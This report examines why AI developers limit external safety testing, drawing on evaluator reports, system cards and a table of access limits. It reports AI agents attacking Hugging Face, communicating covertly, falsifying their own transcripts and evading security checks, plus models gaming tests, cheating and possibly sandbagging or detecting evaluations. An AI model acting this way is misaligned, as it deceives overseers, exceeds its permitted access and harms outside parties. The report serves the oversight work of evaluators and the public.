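# Why AI developers limit outside testing: judging security, commercial and schedule motives from the evidence

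## Outside testing of AI models, the limits placed on it and the possible reasons

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and a handful of companies build them, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Before a company releases such a model, it tests whether the model can, for example, break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon, and whether it misleads its users. Companies do much of this testing themselves and leave some to external evaluators, who are people or organizations outside the developer that test its models or its safety practices. Developers often include results from both in a system card, a document published with the model that reports its tests, risks and safeguards.

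External evaluators work largely on terms that the developer sets. They often get little time, shallow access to the model or limited freedom to publish, and often nobody tells the public why. The reason affects how far anyone should trust the results. A developer may keep a model's internals from testers because it fears theft of the model, wants to stop a rival from learning how the model works, or prefers that nobody look too closely, and the restriction looks the same from outside in each case.

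### Who tests, and when

Governments run some of the testing bodies. Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its American counterpart, a division of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) describes the American body as a bit player and the British one as far larger and more powerful. Most other evaluators are nonprofits and small research companies. METR measures how long a task an AI system can complete by itself, Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions, and SecureBio tests what models can do in biology. One estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* puts the whole field at a few dozen organisations worldwide.

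OpenAI named the British and American institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs in its answer to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. It said that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its model o3 (copies saved during training) as well as the final launch candidates. But according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), evaluators until recently often worked on only the final checkpoint, shortly before the public release. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice.

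Apollo objects to this timing, arguing that some of the worst dangers arise earlier, when a company's own staff already use the model. Long before release, a model that works against its developer might tamper with its successor. UK AISI has made a related argument for testing at intervals across a model's life, for instance when a model in training beats the best previous results or when a released model gains a new tool.

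In the autumn of 2026 developers began to admit embedded assessors, external evaluators who work inside the company for weeks or months with access to internal records and staff. Anthropic announced the first partnership in mid-September, with the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI approves each team member and can choose which employees the team may speak to.

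Almost none of this outside testing is compulsory. NPR reported that no law mandated outside evaluation, and that the European Union's AI Act recommended it to large developers without requiring it. Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026. At a later meeting with officials, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A developer with no obligation to give outsiders access doesn't have to explain why it gave so little, which is a large part of why motives are hard to determine.

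### What a developer can hold back

An access limit is any restriction on which model an evaluator may test, how deeply, for how long and with what information, or on what the evaluator may publish. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that a developer can grant or refuse: access to the model, information about it, and time.

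Access to the model ranges from black-box to white-box. With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model questions or tasks and reads its replies, sometimes including the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces on the way to an answer. A developer may go further and provide a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, or switch off the classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous requests and replies. Grey-box access exposes some of the model's inner workings. The evaluator may see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next word, or may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data the evaluator chooses. White-box access exposes all of the inner workings, including the activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works) and the gradients (which show how a change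 in each internal setting would change the output).

Testers with deeper access to a model can find more. To measure how often a model gives a dangerous answer, a tester with black-box access has to ask repeatedly and count, while one with log-probabilities can estimate the chance far more directly. Questioning may also never reveal a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input sets off. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box testing on a closed commercial model. That may be changing. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, researchers from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, will analyse OpenAI's models during training runs.

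Information covers what the developer knows and the evaluator does not: the training data, the configuration customers will use, the developer's own test results, and the safeguards. Developers can share this information in varying detail. For its own test results, a developer might give only an assurance, as OpenAI once did when it assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict its internal ones. It might instead describe its methods and sample sizes, or hand over full reports and transcripts.

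The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show how they will meet the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators often get far fewer (SecureBio had four with OpenAI's Astra). In a short window, they can run the tests they already have, but they usually cannot design new ones, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model, or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons.

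Charnock and colleagues combine the three aspects into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, checkpoints, chains of thought and switchable classifiers | Minimal on training data, configuration and internal tests; somewhat more on safeguards | At least 20 business days |
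| AL2 | Adds log-probabilities, control over sampling, fine-tuning and classifier responses | Adds technical settings and a detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards a custom objective and the classifiers themselves | Adds a breakdown of the datasets, full internal reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

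Charnock and colleagues match these levels to three phrases in the Code ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative"), though they concede that the Code can be read in other ways. Even AL1 requires 20 business days, so a developer that allows a week falls below the lowest level on time, whatever else it provides. They also judge that frontier companies could clearly provide AL2 today, since interfaces that keep the model on the developer's servers, together with non-disclosure agreements, would deal with most of the remaining risk. If they are right, security by itself is a weak explanation for refusing log-probabilities. But they worked from public documents, and a company's security staff may know of weaknesses that outsiders do not.

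A fourth kind of limit, control over publication, lies outside this scheme. An evaluator could have deep access and a month to use it and still be unable to tell anyone what it found. METR (2026) opened its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by noting that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. Other controls are milder. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. A developer may also ask for a redaction, the removal of information from an evaluator's report before it appears. Apollo's terms, quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, allow OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion,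 but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Somebody will have to judge the motive for a request to decide whether it breaks that condition. OpenAI has published an account of the confidentiality and publication terms it uses with testers. Evaluators told NPR that no industry-wide standard governs what their reports include or leave out.

### Reasons a developer might have

A developer has a security reason for limiting outside testing if it wants to prevent theft of the model, misuse of its capabilities, or harm done by the model during testing. These dangers require different precautions. Calling them all "security" makes it easy for a developer to defend a limit by citing a danger that the limit does not reduce.

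The main theft concern is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, because anyone who copies them has the model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models of the time in the tens of millions of dollars, and noted that governments and developers increasingly treat protecting weights as a matter of national security. Activations and gradients can also help an attacker reconstruct parts of a model. Fear of theft is therefore a good reason to refuse white-box access, or to grant it only on the developer's premises or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examined the threats to such remote evaluations and the technical safeguards against them. Fear of theft gives very little reason to cut a black-box test from four weeks to one.

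Even without stealing a model, a malicious tester could ask a helpful-only version for help with a cyberattack, and an honest tester's notes on how to get around the safeguards would help criminals if they leaked. This concern grows as models become more capable. In September 2026 OpenAI placed Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to be placed there. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model needs no step-by-step human direction to discover new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out attacks that use them, provided it has suitable tools and access. A company with such a model has good reason to vet the people who get the helpful-only version and to keep ways around the safeguards unpublished. That reason doesn't extend to withholding information such as the number of times the company ran its own tests.

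A model can cause harm during testing even if the testers are entirely trustworthy. Evaluators often give a model tools, and sometimes a network connection, inside an enclosure meant to contain it. On 4 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two external testing partners had identified incidents in which a model acted outside the intended boundaries of the test. OpenAI attributed the incidents to the testing configurations and controls, combined with the growing capabilities of recent models. The fitting response to this risk is to improve the enclosure, or to pause that type of test until a better one exists. Tests that consist of questions and written answers carry very little of this risk, and requests for documents carry none.

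A developer has a commercial reason to limit testing when it wants to protect trade secrets, competitive position, reputation or revenue. Bucknall and colleagues point to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which left out the model's architecture and cited "the competitive landscape". That report was written for the public rather than for evaluators bound to confidentiality, but the information being protected is the same. Bucknall and colleagues also list incentives that are harder to defend publicly. A company might keep its training data private to shield itself from copyright claims. It might also obscure which version of a model the evaluators tested, so that it can submit a version that does well in safety tests and sell one that does well with customers. Any developer has these incentives, and Bucknall and colleagues do not accuse any particular company of acting on them.

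A developer may limit testing for schedule reasons, either to keep a release date or because it lacks the time before that date to arrange fuller testing. Suppose a developer finishes a model two weeks before its announced launch. Outsiders can then have at most two weeks with the finished version before release. To give them 20 business days, the developer must either delay the launch or hand over an earlier version, which may differ from the one it sells. Charnock and colleagues count both among the drawbacks of longer testing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, explained the rush differently, telling NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". This better explains why evaluators accept short testing periods than why developers want them.

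Besides security, commercial and schedule motives, a limit on outside testing may reflect government direction, meaning that a government ordered or requested it, whatever the developer would have chosen. Government direction is central to the 2026 dispute over UK AISI and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which involves a White House request. Outsiders have trouble checking for it. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September, so outsiders could not compare a developer's conduct with what the government had asked of it. Some lines of authority are also informal. In November, PBS News carried an Associated Press report that officials at CAISSI had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Such a request does not itself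 limit any evaluator's access, but it could allow political wishes to reach the testers with little written record.

Developers may also limit outside testing because they are short of staff and computing power. Somebody has to set up the secure interface, screen the testers and answer their questions, and Charnock and colleagues point out that a company may have no staff with experience of this, or none to spare. Computing power is also scarce, and the developer often supplies it. For example, METR has disclosed that it uses AI companies' products without paying for all the computing it consumes. The shortage is partly a choice, since the company decides how many people and how much computing power to set aside for outsiders.

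### Where the reasons run together

Bucknall and colleagues use sets to define the conflict between developer and evaluator. P_M is the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. A privacy problem exists whenever the two sets overlap (P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅). An item belongs to P_M whatever the owner's reason for wanting it private, so the definition does not distinguish a company that fears theft from one that fears a competitor such as Google.

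Security and commercial motives overlap most clearly when a developer withholds a model's architecture. The number, size and arrangement of the layers can embody costly research that a competitor would like to have, and the same details help someone who wants to reconstruct the model without permission. OpenAI's GPT-4 report cited both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models, in one sentence, as reasons for leaving the architecture out. The motives also overlap for other kinds of access. An evaluator who sees log-probabilities can work out some of the model's internal dimensions from them, so a developer might withhold them to keep a trade secret or to hinder a thief, and the refusal would look the same either way. A description of how a model's safety filters work would help people get past them, and it would also help a rival, because good safeguards are part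 of what makes a powerful model fit to sell.

Security and commercial reasons are harder to tell apart when papers and contracts group them together. Charnock and colleagues count leaks of intellectual property among security risks, along with the reputational damage a company might suffer if a model's worrying behaviour became public. This report treats reputational damage as a commercial matter. Mother Jones reported that under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Unless OpenAI says which of these applies, a reader cannot tell why it refused.

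Security and schedule also overlap, because security checks take time. If a developer needs ten working days to screen an evaluator's staff and prepare an isolated environment, and the launch is twenty working days away, half of that time is gone before testing begins. The developer could truthfully say that security shortened the test, but it would also be true that the developer knew about the checks and could have started them earlier or launched later, as a critic might reply.

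Cases like this have mixed motives, meaning that two or more reasons contributed to the same limit. They are probably common, because a large company's decision passes through security staff, lawyers, product managers and executives, who can agree on a restriction without agreeing on why. Sometimes any one of the reasons would have been enough, so removing the security concern would have changed nothing, and sometimes all of them were needed. Mixed motives differ from pretext, which is a stated reason that did not influence the decision and that hides the one that did. A company that mentions its security concern but not its commercial one has left out part of the truth, but the security concern was not a pretext if it contributed to the decision.

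### The limit, the stated reason and the actual reason

Arguments about access easily confuse whether a limit existed, what reason the developer gave for it, and what reason moved the decision. METR's note on GPT-5.6 Sol shows that there was a limit, because the post needed OpenAI's approval. The note attributes this to the sensitive information that METR had received. Although OpenAI had to approve the post, this is not strictly a stated reason, meaning one that the developer itself has given on the record. The word "sensitive" also leaves the actual reason open, since it could describe a working method for defeating the safeguards, an unannounced product or an embarrassing test result.

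The motive for a limit can be unknown even when the limit itself is well documented. Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work at OpenAI. In December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly so far that the team could not determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users. Even with desks at OpenAI, Apollo's staff may, like everyone else, be guessing at why OpenAI did this.

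Evidence of a developer's actual reason for limiting outside testing has to come from internal messages, the testimony of people who took part in the decision, or the developer's later conduct, such as whether it lifts the limit once the danger it named has passed. Silence proves little either way, since a company with a good security reason may not want to reveal the weakness that worries it. Showing that a danger was real does not establish the reason either, because a company with a model worth stealing may still have kept testers out because of the launch date.

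## What evaluators say about the access they received

External evaluators have to work within the limits on testing, and many describe those limits when they publish their results. METR has done so for years, and *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen of its model evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026. Twelve came from partnerships with developers. The other three, all on DeepSeek and Qwen models, involved no company. The reports on OpenAI's models are the most useful here because they show how one evaluator dealt with one developer over about eighteen months.

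### Seven days, then fifteen

According to the GPT-4.5 system card (OpenAI, 2025), METR had seven days with the model before OpenAI released it in February 2025. METR tested an earlier checkpoint, and OpenAI shared a subset of its internal test results with some context for interpreting them. METR ran quick experiments with a scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps) that suited an older model, o1. Its results seemed to agree with the benchmark scores OpenAI had shared, which put GPT-4.5 between GPT-4o and o1. METR's part of the card does not explain why it had seven days. It ends with the caveat that tests of a fully trained model "only allow third parties to make limited safety assurances".

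METR had about twice as long to test o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released that April. According to OpenAI's system card, the work spanned 15 days, again on earlier checkpoints and with a subset of internal results. METR still said it had done the work "in a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds, as TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported. METR expected that more effort could raise the models' scores, so its estimate that o3 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 50 percent reliability is better read as a lower bound.

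A longer test would not have answered every question. METR caught o3 tampering with its tests in roughly 1 percent of all attempts, and in 5 of 24 runs of one task that measured the speed of a piece of code. A model that games a test might also sandbag, meaning hide what it can do, and another two weeks of reading outputs would have done little to settle whether o3 did. METR noticed no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs but warned that it might not show up there, and that reliable detection would probably require the model's internal reasoning. Apollo Research, which tested the same models for deception, also pointed to internal reasoning traces as a way to learn more.

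A developer's general list of what it made available doesn't show what any one evaluator tested. OpenAI said that outside assessors had received o3's final launch candidates, but its account of METR's work mentions only earlier checkpoints. Both statements can be true, because METR may have had the final versions and not tested them. The length of access can also be unclear. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation of public figures by miclchen, reports that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before GPT-4's launch but did not state how long they had the model. miclchen also warns that access given seven days before a launch does not imply seven days of evaluation, and that many developers never disclose a duration, so the known figures may not be typical.

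The difference between seven days with GPT-4.5 and fifteen with o3 counts slightly against a security explanation for the length of access, though two cases are very few. Fear of theft has little bearing on how long a black-box test lasts, and fear of misuse would, if anything, predict less time with o3, the more capable model. OpenAI may have thought that GPT-4.5 needed less checking, since it described it as "not a frontier model" and placed it below o1 and o3-mini on most of its tests for dangerous capabilities. It may also have been short of time or staff. The two cases do not help to choose among the explanations other than security.

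### What changed from GPT-5 onwards

These complaints about time date from early 2025. In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, says OpenAI gave METR and other evaluators much more access than usual for GPT-5, released that August. She says the extra access and better methods made the evaluation more meaningful than METR's evaluations of past models.

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR had been unable to settle that question for o3 from its outputs. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. OpenAI was by then letting outsiders examine the reasoning of a newer model, so if it had earlier withheld such material for security reasons, it had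 either found a precaution that satisfied it or changed its mind about the danger.

OpenAI also had material removed from the GPT-5 report. When a reader asked what had been redacted, Lucas Sato of METR listed details and wording of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI on 1 August, six days before the release. He said none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also confirmed that METR had tested the version called gpt-5-thinking and agreed that the report should have specified this, though he pointed out that OpenAI's system card was clearer.

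By early 2026 Anthropic was also letting METR check the reasoning behind its safety claims. It gave METR the unredacted version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and METR (2026) reviewed both Anthropic's case and the redactions in the public version. For another METR review of the risks of automating AI research, Anthropic supplied a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, and that the case relied substantially on non-public evidence. This kind of access bears on motive more directly than extra days do, because an outsider who has read the removed passages can judge whether they contain anything dangerous, and so whether security could explain their removal.

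METR then carried out a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering 16 February to 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies let it use their most capable internal models and gave it specific non-public information, such as how their own staff used those models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence went into the public report. In that public report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR states that no company's redactions removed anything important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

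In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), along with the raw chain of thought, a setup guide for its Codex software, and updated answers to a questionnaire from the joint exercise. METR's list of what OpenAI provided does not include the number of days of access. METR's main measurement was extremely uncertain, mostly because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold, a problem unrelated to access. If METR counted cheating as failure, the model could complete tasks of about 11.3 hours half the time. If it counted cheating as success, the figure passed 270 hours. METR considered neither figure robust. Its view that the model was not far beyond the state of the art relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

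METR's caveat about access concerned later models. OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported them. If a future model shows less of this misbehavior, METR will not know whether the model behaves better or has learned to evade OpenAI's monitoring. METR wrote that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation could not determine which, because doing so "requires deep access to internal systems".

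Apollo's complaints also shifted from having too few days to test, the complaint of early 2025, to having too little access and testing at the wrong stage. Some models can now recognise a test and behave better during it, a problem known as evaluation awareness, and Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access, including white-box access. Apollo's entry for GPT-5.6 Sol in *Scheming research* reports no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims of its own) than in recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints. But in late September Apollo wrote that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught that summer's Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

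METR's newest listed model evaluation, dated 22 September 2026, covers Claude Opus 5.5 and was made in partnership with Anthropic. METR's most detailed account of working conditions, though, comes from the Hugging Face investigation.

### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI agreed on 29 July to an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names the investigators as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. They planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six days there in all. They did not have most of the relevant records until the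 third visit. Those records were transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and entries from a message board that the agents had used to communicate without permission.

| Visit | Agent transcripts | Message-board entries | What METR could say afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then all 1.2 million late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
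| 5–6 August | The same set, about 285 | The same 1.2 million | A better understanding, but most of the relevant activity probably missing |
| 15–16 August | A wider set, bringing the total to about 1,300 | The same 1.2 million | A bit over 90 percent of the agents' message-board activity covered |

Other conditions improved during the investigation. OpenAI raised the limit on the investigators' analysis from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute (a token is a word or part of one). It also switched off filters that had interfered with their work, and nine OpenAI researchers spoke to them in some depth. But the investigators had to request data because they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not query the main model involved.

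The scope was narrower than the level of access might suggest. The investigators answered seven agreed questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. Six closely resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed. The investigation left out three of METR's other proposed topics, including how the behaviour had arisen in training. It also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. METR gives no reason for these exclusions in its description of the scope. They spared OpenAI an outside judgement of its own conduct, but they also suited a short visit by specialists in how models behave.

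The dates show how easily a limit on access can change when others report it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR says the period began on 26 June, though virtually all the transcripts it reviewed came from 7 July or later.

METR reported OpenAI's explanation for several of the other limits, which evaluators seldom do. OpenAI said it chose the start date of 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to an internal system that day, and the end date of 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. The transcripts and Hugging Face's account supported the end date, but confirming the start date was outside the scope. OpenAI also said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, and that its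 own researchers could not use it either. This security reason fits the limit well, since a company trying to keep evidence from outsiders would not need to lock out its own staff.

OpenAI said it withheld fuller data in early August for lack of time. METR had proposed a broader set of records on 3 August but offered to proceed without it if it could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted, saying the full set would take substantial additional time to put together. In its next draft, of 7 August, METR warned that its transcripts contained only a minority of the relevant activity. On 12 August OpenAI confirmed this with a larger sample, put the share at roughly 30 percent, and invited the investigators back to see a more complete set. OpenAI's later conduct fits the reason it gave, because it did produce most of the data after spending more time on the work. The warning probably helped as well,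 because without more records, an independent report would soon have been published saying that the investigators had missed most of the events.

METR gives "IP" (intellectual property) as the reason for many of the redactions. METR's private report contained more than a hundred direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the published report, which paraphrases the rest. OpenAI also removed some quantities, part of METR's method for estimating lost records, and context about how it had trained and used the main model. Protecting intellectual property is a commercial reason on its face. Some of the same details might also help someone copy the model, but METR does not report that OpenAI made that argument. METR is giving OpenAI's reason second-hand, and "IP" is too brief to show what a competitor would have learned from more quotations.

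### What a caveat proves

A published caveat is strong evidence that a limit existed. METR knows how many days it had and which version it tested, and OpenAI could easily contradict it if it got these wrong. Evaluators also have little to gain from inventing a complaint against a company whose cooperation they need. Apollo was working in OpenAI's offices when it said publicly in December 2026 that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot.

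Caveats are also good evidence of a limit's effect, especially when the evaluator could compare results with and without the limit. In April 2025 METR could only predict that more work would raise o3's scores. In August 2026 it analysed a partial set of records and then a nearly complete one, so it could report what the partial set had not shown. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, and they eventually found this in at least 96 transcripts. The fuller records also let them reconstruct the order of events. More data did not make up for the shortage of time, however. METR says that during the final visit the team did not have time to read and use much of its own analysis of how the agents organised themselves into teams or evaded security checks.

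Evaluators' statements about access call for some caution because evaluators have an interest in the issue. METR and Apollo have both proposed deeper outside assessments that they would carry out themselves. An evaluator may also be tempted to blame a disappointing result on the testing conditions. METR did not do this in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, where it attributed the enormous uncertainty to the model's cheating, so not every caveat in that report is a complaint about OpenAI's access terms.

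Caveats are much weaker evidence of motive. An evaluator usually learns that it will have seven days from an employee who may not have made the decision, and it does not attend the meeting where the company decides. The wording of the Hugging Face report reflects this. METR describes the checks it made, and writes that "OpenAI stated" or "OpenAI attested" anything it did not check. A reason reported this way is no more credible than it would be in an OpenAI press release, because METR's independence adds credibility only to claims METR tested, such as the end date.

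### Why evaluators may say less than they know

Evaluators face several pressures when they publish, and most lead them to say less. The first is confidentiality terms, which the public rarely sees, although Reuters has examined one evaluation contract. These terms cover the material most likely to reveal a developer's reasons, such as internal schedules, discussions with staff and the details of a security weakness, so an evaluator could know exactly why it got a week of access and be unable to say.

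METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that OpenAI would review its GPT-5.6 Sol report for confidential information and intellectual property, but would not approve or reject its conclusions about risk. METR said that it made no changes to its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But it acknowledged that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and it told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR was relying on OpenAI's good will. The terms that OpenAI agreed with embedded assessors in November 2026 put part of that understanding into writing.

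The review went further in the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI had agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. It gave feedback or redactions on 2, 12, 20 and 24 August, and the report appeared on 26 August, at the same time as OpenAI's own. METR says that the investigators made corrections and changed structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to feedback that went beyond redactions. In June, METR had said that review did not affect its tone. The difference may be innocent, since this was a long report on events that OpenAI was still piecing together, and OpenAI's staff would have spotted real mistakes. But emphasis and tone affect how worried readers are, and nobody outside can compare the drafts.

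The investigators also wanted developers to invite outsiders again. METR takes no payment for this work, though it accepted free computing for the investigation, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate. It needs access from developers, who can withhold it without breaking a contract. In a footnote, METR says the investigators were "consciously aware" that their work might discourage companies from bringing in outside researchers after serious incidents, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They add that they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions. The admission is unusually frank, and the same concern probably affects many evaluators who have not acknowledged it. Concern about future access can be reasonable, because the public would learn less if a harsh report led every developer to investigate its next incident alone.

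A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI alone, accusing it of demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, and suggested that legislation might have to compel companies to submit. METR was much more positive, praising OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and calling the exercise an excellent precedent. Both views can be right, because a company can be generous compared with past practice and still control what the public reads.

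However, the investigators state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This deserves considerable weight. They designed the statement to show whether OpenAI had removed something important that the two sides could not agree how to describe. Had that happened, the investigators could have changed the wording, and readers would have known that something was missing, though not what. To use the statement to hide a damaging cut, three named researchers would have had to stake their reputations on a falsehood that OpenAI's employees could expose.

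However, the statement covers only what OpenAI took out, not sentences the investigators softened or decided not to write, or records they never received. And "important to our conclusions" refers to conclusions about the seven agreed questions, none of which was about why OpenAI set its limits. The investigators could have come across OpenAI's reasons in a conversation or a document, seen them redacted, and still signed the statement truthfully.

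## How often developers give a reason for a limit

Of eleven releases from 2025 and 2026 with a documented limit on outside testing, developers have given a reason on record for three. An evaluator who documents a limit in detail may not know why the developer set it, or may not be free to say. The system card would be a natural place for the developer to explain the limit, since it already describes the outside testing.

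The eleven cases come from three sources. Nine are from miclchen's compilation, which quotes system cards and evaluators' reports. One is from OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), an account of how the company works with outside assessors, and one is from METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. miclchen compiled the list with AI help and asks readers to check the original documents. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* confirms the date miclchen gives for that model.

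Each release counts once. A testing period counts as a limit if it was clearly shorter than the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice. "None found" means that no reason appears where the limit is stated. A reason could appear elsewhere in a system card, so developers may have given reasons more often than this count shows. CAISI is the earlier name of CAISSI, the American government's testing body.

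| Release | Outside testers named | Access limit | Disclosed by | Developer's stated reason | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | Most of METR's work done in one week | METR | None found | None |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | Seven days with an earlier checkpoint | OpenAI | None found | None |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR, Apollo Research | 15 days for METR, on earlier checkpoints | OpenAI | None found | None |
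| gpt-oss (August 2025) | None named | Review of OpenAI's methods in place of independent tests | OpenAI | Resources "not commonly available outside of major AI labs" | Practical |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR, SecureBio, Irregular | OpenAI's approval needed for METR's report | METR | "both confidentiality and factual accuracy" | Unclear |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week | Anthropic | None found | None |
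| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks | METR | None found | None |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI, CAISI | Eight days for UK AISI, one week for CAISI | Anthropic | None found | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI, CAISI, Apollo Research | Three working days for UK AISI, one week for CAISI | Anthropic | None found | None |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, UK AISI | Eight days for SecureBio | OpenAI | None found | None |
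| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | OpenAI's approval needed for METR's report | METR | Same general policy as for GPT-5 | Unclear |

Eight of the eleven limits concern time, and none of those comes with a stated reason. The other three restrict what testers could do or publish, and the reasons for them appear only on OpenAI's page on external testing. The releases are few and come from just two companies, so three in eleven can't be read as a rate for the industry.

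GPT-5 is in the table for its publication terms because METR had more time with it. According to miclchen, METR received a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, four weeks before release, and worked on it for three weeks.

Some of the recorded times may not be limits set by a developer. OpenAI did set the length for GPT-4.5, since its card states that METR "was given access" for seven days. But for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR recorded only how long its own work took. It may have been offered more time and had other work to do, in which case the developer has no limit to explain. The records also don't always make clear whether "days" means working days or calendar days. OpenAI gives 15 days for the work on o3 and METR gives three weeks, which agree if OpenAI counted working days.

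### Less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5

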